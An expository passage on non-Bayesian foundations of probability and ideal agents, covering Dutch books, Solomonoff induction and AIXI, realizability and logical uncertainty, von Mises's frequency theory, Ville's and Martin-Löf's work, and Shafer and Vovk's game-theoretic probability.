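# Non-Bayesian foundations of probability and the theory of ideal agents

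## The ideal Bayesian agent and what it assumes

The theory of ideal agents is the study of how a reasoner with unlimited memory and computing time ought to form beliefs and choose actions. The usual answer is that it should be a Bayesian agent, which starts from a prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before any evidence. It revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. Non-Bayesian foundations of probability give up some part of this picture. Several define probability without reference to anyone's beliefs, for instance as a long-run frequency. Others keep beliefs but let an agent hold many probability distributions at once or be unsure about mathematics. The work comes from statistics, philosophy and computer science. It matters especially to computer scientists because the best-known mathematical definition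 of a perfectly intelligent machine is a Bayesian agent.

### Beliefs as betting odds

For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, and bets are the standard way to measure it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents, its probability for rain is 0.3.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti turned this into an argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. No probability may fall below 0 or rise above 1, a certain truth gets 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible claims add up to the probability that one or the other holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the theorem behind this argument, which is that an agent whose prices break any of these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money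 whatever happens. In an example from a supplement to the encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, an agent believes a claim to degree 0.51 and also believes its denial to degree 0.51, so it will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to get $1. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose prices obey the laws.

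David Lewis devised a similar argument for conditioning, the rule that after learning evidence E, an agent's new probability for a hypothesis A should be P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E). Suppose an agent gives E probability 0.5 and gives A probability 0.6 on the supposition that E is true, but plans to move to 0.5 for A if it learns E. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and the sale is cancelled if E is false. He also sells it, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true. If E is false, the agent loses the 5 cents. If E is true, it collects the 10 cents but sells its ticket on A back at its new price of 50 cents, and again loses 5 cents overall.

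An agent can refuse to bet, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that prices which permit a sure loss also permit a sure gain if someone will take the losing side. The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't show that incoherent agents will go broke. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, it shows a defect in how they value things, because they approve each bet in a package that is bound to lose. The argument for conditioning is weaker still, since, as Bas van Fraassen observed, it applies only to an agent who commits in advance to some other rule.

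The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. None of this determines the agent's prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls this the "Bayesian establishment view", according to which rationality requires coherence and conditioning but leaves the choice of prior free.

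### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting point meant to serve for every problem. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. The universal probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

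A program is minimal here if cutting bits off its end would stop it printing x. A particular 10-bit program turns up with probability 2^−10, about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves the chance. Strings with short programs therefore get most of the probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains a second route to essentially the same probabilities. Every hypothesis that a computer can at least approximate from below gets the weight 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description. This weighting, which favors hypotheses with shorter descriptions, is the universal prior.

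Some programs print a few symbols and then never print another, so the probabilities of "x then 0" and "x then 1" may sum to less than the probability of x. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Sterkenburg treats the missing probability as a formal necessity, but others have interpreted it as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance that should be represented by a set of distributions.

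The universal prior is attractive because it guarantees a bound on log loss. A forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses −log2 q bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4 and none for certainty. Over a sequence, the losses add up to −log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Let h be any hypothesis with prior weight w. The mixture's probability for a sequence x is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w × h(x), so it is at least w × h(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds h's by at most −log2 w. A hypothesis with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2^−100, so the mixture loses at most about 100 bits more than that hypothesis. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gets the same bound directly from the length of the program.

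That excess is the forecaster's regret, the gap between its performance and that of a stated benchmark. The bound on regret is the same after a thousand observations as after a billion, and it holds on every sequence, even one that no program generates. A regret of 100 bits spread over a million observations is a ten-thousandth of a bit per observation. If a program outputs the exact sequence, the number of wrong predictions is also bounded. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a bound of about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, so with a 100-bit program the forecaster makes at most about 140 wrong predictions, however long the sequence runs.

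Marcus Hutter built an agent on this prior in 2000 and named it AIXI. In each cycle, the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, and the universal prior weights these programs as before. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected total reward under the resulting mixture, with later rewards discounted to keep the total finite. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weights the rewards by the mixture's probabilities, and takes the first step of the best plan. Many researchers treat AIXI as the gold standard for a general agent because its definition isn't specific to any task.

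### Someone has to choose the prior

Treating all possibilities alike does not avoid the choice of prior, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Rathmanner and Hutter consider 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. An agent could give equal probability to each possible number of black balls, or to each of the 2^1000 possible sequences. The second prior strongly favors a roughly even split, since vastly more sequences have about 500 black balls than have nearly all black. It also makes learning impossible, since after 999 black balls in a row, the agent's probability that the next is black is still exactly one half.

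Rathmanner and Hutter hold that the universal prior settles the matter and call it "completely objective". There are two reasons to doubt this.

The ideal Bayesian agent can't be computed. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Given any forecaster that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by checking its forecast at each step and writing down whichever symbol it gave a probability of at most one half. The forecaster loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because this recipe computes it, so some fixed program predicts it perfectly and the forecaster's regret grows without limit. No computable forecaster can therefore have Solomonoff's guarantee. A computer can approach Solomonoff's predictions in the limit, but the user can never know how close the current answer is. AIXI is even harder to compute.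 Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even an endless computation can't converge on its choices, partly because it can't settle whether two actions are exactly tied. A version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best reward can be approximated in the limit.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. For forecasting, changing machines changes the bounds only by a constant, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg notes that any forecasting method in actual use counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal on some universal machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out none of them.

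For an agent that acts, even the constant is no longer reassuring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from any computable policy, however poor. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, a state they call hell. They then form a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for small ε. The new prior is still universal because every hypothesis keeps some weight.

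While the agent follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see without the threat, so no evidence changes the relative weights of the two components. If it departs, it can expect at most ε/(1+ε), because the hell environment gives no reward and rewards never exceed 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward exceeds ε. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages 1/3 per round, while random guessing would average 1/2.

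With ε at 1/1000, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. That handicap would barely affect a pure forecaster's predictions, but it can keep AIXI from ever trying anything new.

The paper also shows that the main results meant to prove AIXI is best fail to do so. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But every policy is Pareto optimal, since for any policy and any rival there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. AIXI also scores highest on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The paper concludes that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the machine.

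The rigged machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they imitate each other and found that none exists. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this and approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whichever machine is used. But it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous, and it can meet this standard by entering a trap where the best reward still available is low.

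### The truth must be among the hypotheses

Most theorems about Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that the agent gives the true environment a prior probability above zero. In game theory, this condition is called a "grain of truth".

If an agent's prior rules out the truth, ordinary data can make the agent nearly certain of a falsehood. For example, an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and it starts with even odds between the two, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the surplus is 10 and the odds for 70% are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. A fair coin strays at least this far from an even split in more than a third of 100-toss runs.

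More data makes the problem worse, because after 10,000 tosses a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is typical, and the odds in favor of one bias over the other then exceed 10^36 to 1. The surplus also returns to zero repeatedly, so over an endless run the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty of one bias and near-certainty of the other. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses the case as an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference in science, where nobody can guarantee that the true model is among those considered.

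The log-loss guarantee still holds, but only relative to the listed hypotheses. The agent never falls more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses, but both predict poorly, so in the long run it loses about 0.13 bits per toss more than someone who always says 50%. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists other failures that can occur without realizability: forecasts may not match observed frequencies, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily far off, and the agent may misidentify what causes what.

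A larger set of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. The online essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that considers every possible bias of the coin, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each block, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, and that side never appears in the next block, which is twice as long.

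The universal prior nearly solves the realizability problem for a forecaster who only observes the world, because it includes every computable hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant deny that AIXI must assume the world is computable, since its predictions are competitive with those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like. However, every existing proof that AIXI's *actions* are good does assume realizability.

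A real agent is part of the world it predicts, so it would need room for a model of itself as large as itself, and for a model of everything else. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a non-Bayesian alternative, making this objection: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." An agent can only run hypotheses that require less computation than the agent itself, so it gives probability zero to the truth about any world that contains it.

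A reader of that essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a box takes in any network and reports either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all, without your knowing which. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general, but if you submit a network in which every point is linked to every other, you can identify the box from a single answer. The objection is valid, and someone replying in the same thread accepted it but called such cases contrived, because exploiting the trick in the real world would require a feasible list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

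An opponent of equal power makes things harder still. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, each trying to predict the other and win. If Ann expects rock, she plays paper, but if Bob foresees this, he plays scissors and Ann's prediction is wrong. Any pair of definite predictions fails in the same way, and if each player tries to simulate the other's reasoning, neither ever finishes. This is a problem of self-reference, because what an agent predicts depends on its own predictions, policy or reasoning. Realizability may be false in ordinary learning, but it is at least consistent, while Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can be inconsistent in games. Game theory avoids the contradiction by having each player choose at random, here with probability 1/3 for each move, but it tells the players what to expect without explaining how they could learn it.

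AIXI has the same problem. Its hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses generally don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. However, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use a device called a reflective oracle to construct a class of environments that can contain Bayesian agents of equal power.

### The agent must know every logical consequence

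Nobody has computed the decimal digit of pi at position 10^50, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. A coherent Bayesian can't do this, because coherence requires giving the true digit a probability of 1 and the others 0.

Suppose the digit is 7. This follows from the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, so the digit is 7 in every possible state of the world. A Bayesian divides its probability among those states, so it must give 7 a probability of 1 and the other nine digits 0, even before doing any calculation. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.1 instead, it will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and it will lose 90 cents in every possible state. A bet that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, although here the bookmaker has to calculate the digit to know which ticket to buy.

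This requirement is called logical omniscience. Weaker axioms can require a probability of 1 for only the simplest logical truths, which permits doubt about pi. But the agent still loses 90 cents on the same ticket, so the weaker axioms no longer protect it from sure loss. No procedure can meet the strict requirement, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no method decides in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. According to the encyclopedia, the requirement also seems unreasonable, because someone with no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth seems better justified in a confidence of one half than in complete certainty, even if certainty happens to be correct.

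The problem also arises outside mathematics. To condition on an observation, an agent needs to know how probable each hypothesis makes that observation. A hypothesis could specify the exact laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, and the agent could still be unable to work out what it implies for tomorrow morning. The agent would then be unable to tell whether tomorrow's observations count for or against the hypothesis. Uncertainty about facts that computation or proof could settle is called logical uncertainty. It involves self-reference when an agent knows its own program. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a logically omniscient agent of this kind already knows what it will do, so it is unclear what is left to decide. They point to logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, as an early attempt to relax the betting test so that it counts only bets a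 bookmaker with limited computing power could find.

### Three questions

These assumptions supply a test for any rival to the Bayesian ideal.

1. Does it do without a universal prior?
2. Does it cope with an agent that is part of what it predicts?
3. Does it handle uncertainty about logical facts?

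## Von Mises's frequency theory of probability

One way to avoid choosing a prior is to stop treating probability as a matter of belief. In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that a probability is a physical fact about a long run of similar events, which scientists measure much as they measure weight. On his theory, a coin's probability of landing heads depends on how often it does so in repeated tosses.

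Casino operators know that the share of heads stabilises in a long run of coin tosses, and that no system for choosing when to bet changes a gambler's chances. Von Mises turned these two facts into axioms about an idealised infinite sequence, which he called a collective.

### The collective

Write heads as 1 and tails as 0. Shafer and Vovk (2018), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, give the two axioms in plain words:

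1. The share of 1s among the first n terms approaches a limit p as n grows.
2. The share approaches the same p in any subsequence that someone selects without knowledge of the future.

Von Mises defines the probability of a 1 as its limiting relative frequency, p. A place selection is a rule for picking out a subsequence. In deciding whether to include a term, the rule may use the term's position and all the earlier outcomes, but not the term itself. For example, a gambler might bet only on prime-numbered tosses, or only after nine heads in a row.

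The second axiom rules out sequences such as 010101..., where the share of 1s approaches 1/2 but a gambler who bets only on even-numbered positions sees only 1s. It also plays the role of the independence assumption in other theories. If a sequence of fair tosses is divided into pairs, the multiplication rule gives two heads a probability of 1/4, so half of the pairs that begin with heads must also end with heads. Selecting the second toss of each pair that begins with heads must therefore leave the frequency of heads at 1/2, as the axiom requires. Van Lambalgen concludes in *Roots of Randomness* that anyone who reads probabilities as frequencies and accepts the multiplication rule already believes in collectives.

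Textbooks usually derive stable frequencies from the strong law of large numbers. If tosses are independent and each has probability p of heads, then with probability 1 the share of heads converges to p. Von Mises rejected this derivation. To conclude that convergence will actually happen, one must read "probability 1" as "practically always", which already interprets that probability as a frequency. He saw no reason not to interpret every probability the same way from the start.

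### Which selection rules count

The second axiom is too strong if it allows every rule that selects terms by position alone. Given any sequence with infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, we can list the positions of the 1s. The rule "bet on the positions in this list" depends only on position, but it selects 1111... and so changes the frequency of 1s to 1. If every such rule is allowed, no collective can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

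Von Mises answered that nobody could write down the list without first looking at the outcomes, which the axiom forbids. His answer is fair as a description of gambling, but it doesn't yet give a mathematical definition. In 1936 and 1937, Abraham Wald proved consistency by showing that for any countable class of rules (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), there are sequences that satisfy the axiom for every rule in the class.

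A later version of the proof is short. Under fair tossing, any single rule changes the limiting frequency with probability 0. The union of countably many events of probability 0 also has probability 0, so for a countable class of rules, almost every sequence keeps its limiting frequency under every rule in the class. The argument does not work for the class of all rules, because that class is uncountable.

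In 1940 Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, proposed using the countable class of rules that a computer could carry out, because a roulette player can't use a system without a way to calculate its instructions. Church's class is much stricter than some earlier proposals. For example, the sequence made by joining all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) passes every rule that waits for a fixed pattern of recent outcomes. But a short program generates this sequence, so a computable rule can pick out exactly the 1s. For the same reason, no computable sequence is random in Church's sense, and Church accepted that nobody can ever construct an example of a random sequence.

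Van Lambalgen thinks computability is the wrong criterion for selection rules, and that a selection should instead be physically independent of the outcomes. Suppose a gambler bets on one coin whenever a second coin lands heads. No program generates those instructions, but the rule is plainly fair, and the theory needs it to calculate the probability that both coins land heads. Von Mises never settled on a class of allowed selections. In each problem, he assumed only that the sequence would pass the few selections that problem required, and by Wald's theorem this never leads to a contradiction.

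### Ville's sequence

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that no countable class of rules is enough. For any such class, some sequence passes every rule with a limiting frequency of 1/2, even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point in the sequence.

Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein (2018), in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, give a simple construction for a finite list of rules. Each term of the sequence depends on which of the rules would select its position. The term is 0 the first time a particular combination of rules comes up, 1 the second time, 0 the third time, and so on, with a separate count for each combination.

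With two rules, one that selects every position and one that selects each position after a 1, this gives 01 followed by 0011 repeated forever. The frequency of 1s is 1/2 overall, and the terms that follow a 1 are 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Every 1 is paired with an earlier 0 selected by the same combination of rules, so the 1s never outnumber the 0s. Each combination leaves at most one 0 unpaired, and k rules have at most 2^k combinations. In any selected subsequence, the 0s therefore outnumber the 1s by at most 2^k, so the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2 as the subsequence grows.

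That sequence clearly doesn't look like coin tossing, but the recipe works against any finite list of rules. With an infinite list, some combinations of rules might come up only once, which would fill the sequence with 0s. Lieb and colleagues therefore change the recipe to introduce the rules gradually, letting the early combinations recur many times before adding more rules.

In Ville's sequence, heads never outnumber tails. Real coin tosses don't behave like this. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, a standard theorem of probability, the number of heads in n fair tosses will rise above n/2 by nearly √(n ln ln n / 2) infinitely often, and fall below n/2 by as much infinitely often. For a million tosses, this amount is about 1,150 heads.

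A gambler who can vary the stake can also win without limit on the sequence, although choosing when to place a fixed bet gives no advantage in the frequency of wins. For this reason, Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability uses betting strategies in place of selection rules. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, point out that Wald's existence proof already produced one-sided sequences, although Wald didn't discuss this.

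Von Mises replied that he accepted the theorem but saw no objection in it. Van Lambalgen defends him, arguing that a version of the law about finite runs of tosses follows from von Mises's axioms, and that we only ever observe finite runs. The version about infinite sequences has no meaning in terms of frequency. To give it one, we would need a collective in which every trial was itself an infinite sequence of tosses, and Ville showed that the law can fail in such a collective.

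The defence preserves the calculations that von Mises wanted to do, but the collective still fails as a description of chance. No one would call a coin fair if tails never fell behind heads. People expect more of randomness than stable frequencies, even if the frequencies are stable in every subsequence on the list.

### Martin-Löf's definition

In 1966 the Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf replaced selection rules with a much broader kind of test. In his test, each string of n bits has size 2^−n, the chance that a series of fair coin tosses begins with it. A sequence fails if there is a single program that, given any positive number ε, lists strings whose sizes add up to at most ε, at least one of which begins the sequence. A sequence is random if no such program exists.

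None of Ville's sequences is random in Martin-Löf's sense. For any n, a program can list every string of n bits in which no initial segment has more 1s than 0s, and each of Ville's sequences begins with a string on that list. These strings make up about 8% of all strings of length 100 and 0.8% of those of length 10,000, and their share shrinks towards zero as n grows. Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that every sequence random in Martin-Löf's sense has a limiting frequency of 1/2 and passes all of Church's rules.

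Martin-Löf's definition keeps the properties von Mises wanted and excludes Ville's counterexamples. But it cannot serve as a frequency theory of probability, because it makes frequencies a consequence of probability, so they cannot define it. Von Mises's slogan was "first the collective, then the probability". Martin-Löf reverses the order. The sizes 2^−n are the probabilities of fair, independent tosses, and they must be specified before we can ask whether a sequence is random.

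### One patient, one choice

A frequency belongs to a sequence of events, so a single event has no probability of its own. In van Lambalgen's example, a woman named Rachel belongs to both the collective of female heavy smokers and the collective of sports car drivers, and the frequency of death at 40 may differ between them, which is the reference-class problem. Von Mises accepted that "the probability that Rachel dies at 40" is at best a figure of speech whose value depends on the collective.

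Doctors have to judge the risk to individual patients. Researchers can follow a population of men with diabetes and count how many have a heart attack within ten years, but Devanesan, in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, observes that on von Mises's theory the probability for one particular man is undefined. Narrowing the class to men of his age, weight and family history makes it more relevant to him but leaves fewer cases to count, and a class that matches him in every respect contains only him.

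The propensity theory of Karl Popper and others tries to give single trials a probability by treating probability as a physical tendency present in each trial. To get from tendencies to frequencies, however, Popper had to assume that events of probability zero can be treated as impossible, a step von Mises had already refused to take. An agent that must make one unrepeated choice faces a practical difficulty, because it has to weigh the possible outcomes without a frequency to use.

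Events that do repeat present a milder version of the problem, since nobody has ever observed an infinite sequence. A run of a million heads is compatible with any limiting frequency, because the first million terms don't affect the limit. Von Mises regarded the infinite sequence as an idealisation, like the perfect lines of geometry. Bruno de Finetti replied that the analogy fails, because a physical theory that captured every relevant detail could in principle predict exactly, while probability theory would even then allow large deviations from its predictions. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports this reply and agrees with it. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) still defends a theory close to von Mises's, in which the stability of frequencies is a well-tested scientific hypothesis. It suggests stating how precisely a frequency must settle instead of relying on infinity.

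### Frequencies that never settle

Sometimes the frequency has no limit. In the sequence of doubling blocks that misled the Bayesian agent, the share of heads keeps swinging between about 2/3, at the end of each block of heads, and about 1/3, at the end of each block of tails. For von Mises, heads then has no probability. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, allow such sequences by dropping the requirement of a limit. They collect every value that the running frequency comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. For this sequence, those values form the whole interval from 1/3 to 2/3.

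The top of the interval is the upper probability and the bottom is the lower probability. Both can be interpreted in terms of money. Suppose an insurer must pay out $1 for every head. If it charges a premium of 67 cents per toss, its average loss per toss will eventually stay below any positive amount, however small. If it charges 60 cents, its average loss will repeatedly come close to 7 cents per toss, because towards the end of each long block of heads it has paid out an average of nearly 67 cents per toss.

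With more than two possible outcomes, the same procedure gives a set of probability distributions, whose closed convex hull is a credal set. To condition on an event, Fröhlich and colleagues count only the trials in which it occurred, which recovers the standard updating rule for such sets. Conversely, they prove that when there are finitely many outcomes, any coherent system of upper expectations (the largest expected values over a credal set) matches the long-run behaviour of some sequence. An agent whose beliefs are a set of distributions can then always be read as expecting such a sequence.

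In *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, Walley and Fine (1982) modeled unlinked repetitions of an experiment whose outcomes have only intervals of probability, not exact values. They found that their models favor frequencies that fail to settle, and gave some justification for estimating the intervals from how widely the frequencies fluctuate.

How often this happens is partly an empirical question. Fröhlich and colleagues cite experiments in which frequencies kept drifting over very long periods of observation. But no finite record can show whether a frequency will converge. They therefore treat both convergence and divergence as idealisations, and recommend assuming divergence when the data look unstable. Their theory is also no more help than von Mises's with a single choice, because their insurer cares only about the average over endless repetitions.

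### An agent that relies on frequencies

A frequentist agent needs a class of selection rules instead of a prior, and the choice of class has some of the same arbitrariness as the choice of a universal machine. Fröhlich and colleagues see no compelling reason to make Church's computable rules the standard for every problem. The agent also lacks the guarantee that Solomonoff's forecaster has at every finite stage, because the axioms of the collective put no limits on the next million outcomes.

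The theory has no account of self-reference, where a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. A place selection picks out terms from a sequence that is already fixed, and the gambler's choice to bet has no effect on the coin. But if a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may fill it, and a different forecast would have led to different traffic. Fröhlich and colleagues mention such feedback as one reason frequencies may fail to settle when people act deliberately. Their set of limit values can describe the traffic that resulted, but not what would have happened under other forecasts. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) adds that in adaptive systems, a forecaster's probabilities can be coherent even if the frequencies observed in use never stabilise.

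The theory also has trouble with logical facts. The decimal digits of pi are computable, so a computable rule can work out each digit in advance and select only the sevens. By Church's standard, the digits therefore aren't a collective, and the chance that a given digit is 7 is undefined. Church did suggest studying a narrower class, the primitive recursive rules, which excludes some computable rules. A computer can construct sequences that count as random relative to these rules, even though every term is determined by calculation. Even then, the probability would describe the sequence as a whole, and an agent wondering about the single digit at position 10^50 would be in the same position as Rachel's doctor.

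## Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability

Ville fixed the gap he had found in von Mises's theory by letting the gambler choose how much to bet as well as when. A sequence then counts as random only if no such gambler can get rich on it without risking bankruptcy. Glenn Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, and Vladimir Vovk, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway in London, built a theory of probability on this idea. In the *Introduction* to their book *Probability and Finance*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) offer it as an alternative to measure theory, the standard foundation that Andrei Kolmogorov put into its modern form in 1933. Game-theoretic probability starts from whatever bets are on offer, rather than from a distribution that gives a probability to every event, as measure theory does.

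### The game

The simplest version has three players, called Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality, who move in this order in every round:

1. Forecaster announces a probability p for some event, such as rain tomorrow. This is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.
2. Skeptic buys any number s of tickets at that price. He may buy a fraction of a ticket, and he may also sell tickets, in which case s is negative.
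3. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Skeptic starts with $1, and each round adds s × (y − p) to his capital, where s is the number of tickets he buys, p is the price of each ticket and y is what each one pays. Every player sees all the earlier moves, and Skeptic may never place a bet that could put him in debt. If he buys two 30-cent tickets that each pay $1 for rain, he has $2.40 after a wet day and 40 cents after a dry one. The record of his capital over the rounds is called a capital process, and the larger his capital grows, the worse the forecasts look.

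Forecaster can be a meteorologist, a computer program or a scientific theory, and doesn't need a prior over all possible weather. A meteorologist can look at new satellite images, change methods halfway through the year, and never decide what the forecast would have been if last Tuesday had been dry. The standard approach would treat each forecast as a conditional probability from one distribution fixed at the start. Shafer and Vovk argue that this makes no sense for someone who learns along the way and uses information that nobody modeled. In their game, the evaluation of Forecaster depends only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. The statistician A. Philip Dawid proposed this rule in the 1980s as the prequential principle.

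### Probability as the cost of a payoff

*How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) traces the idea of probability as a price to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in 1654. Suppose two players, Peter and Paul, have to abandon a contest for a prize of 64 pistoles when Peter needs one more round to win and Paul needs two. Fermat imagined two further rounds, counted four equally likely cases, and found that Paul wins in one of them, so he should get 16 pistoles. Pascal reasoned backwards from the next round. Paul's position will be worth 32 pistoles if he wins it, because the players will then be level, and nothing if he loses, so it is worth 16 now.

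Pascal's answer comes with a betting strategy in which Paul stakes 16 pistoles on winning the first round and, if he wins, stakes the resulting 32 on the second. He ends with 64 if he wins both rounds and with nothing otherwise. Scaled to a prize of 1, the strategy costs 1/4, the probability that he wins both rounds.

Shafer and Vovk turn this into a general definition. The upper probability of an event is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can, without risking debt, guarantee having at least 1 if the event happens. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. In Paul's game both are 1/4, because he can bet on every round at a definite price.

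The upper and lower probabilities can differ when some bets are missing. Suppose the only ticket for sale costs 50 cents and pays $1 times the fraction of tomorrow during which it rains. By buying one, Skeptic can turn 50 cents into $1 if it rains all day, and he can't do it for less, so the upper probability of rain all day is 1/2. But if it rains for exactly half the day, the ticket only returns its price, so Skeptic must start with $1 to be sure of having $1. The upper probability that it doesn't rain all day is therefore 1, which makes the lower probability of rain all day 0. A Bayesian would need a definite probability of rain all day, but the game doesn't require one.

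### Sixty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose Forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, and Skeptic always stakes a fifth of his capital on heads. Each head multiplies his capital by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails in any order, he has

1.2^60 × 0.8^40 ≈ 7.5 dollars.

Ville's inequality bounds the chance of such a gain when the forecasts are correct. A capital process that starts at $1 then has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching $C. The reason is that Skeptic's expected capital stays at $1 however he bets at correct odds. Suppose he stops betting once he has $C. Since his capital is never negative, its expected value is at least C times the chance that he has stopped, so that chance is at most 1/C. With a fair coin, this Skeptic therefore has at most a 1/7.5 chance, about 13%, of ever multiplying his money by 7.5.

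A different strategy would have made more from the same tosses. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time, so Skeptic can turn 2.8 cents into $1 if that happens, which multiplies his money by 35. But with 59 heads he would lose everything, whereas he would still have about $5 if he had staked a fifth of his money on each toss.

### Cournot's principle

A low probability doesn't by itself rule anything out, so evidence can't count against a probability model without some further principle. In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot proposed the principle that an event of vanishingly small probability will not happen, just as a heavy cone will not balance on its tip. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) traces the idea through a century of French and Russian mathematics. Émile Borel proposed treating a probability of one in a million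 as negligible on the human scale and 10^−50 as negligible on the cosmic scale.

In its betting form, Cournot's principle is that a strategy chosen in advance will not multiply its starting capital by a large factor if it never risks bankruptcy. The strategy must be chosen in advance because some sequence of 100 fair coin tosses always occurs, even though each sequence has probability 2^−100. A strategy chosen afterwards could bet on the sequence that occurred and multiply its capital by 2^100, but Skeptic has to bet before each toss.

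The philosopher Johannes von Kries objected in 1886 that improbable things still happen, and that a large departure from the expected frequency is only as unlikely as many other unlikely events. Shafer regards this as close to a verbal disagreement, because von Kries would also act as if such a departure will not occur. De Finetti accepted the advice to act this way but thought it followed trivially from the meaning of subjective probability. On his view, a probability only describes a person's choices, so no outcome can show that it was wrong. Under Cournot's principle, an outcome can refute a probability, though not with certainty. This holds even for a history that nobody can repeat, such as the daily record of the stock market since 1896, where von Mises would have had no frequency to measure.

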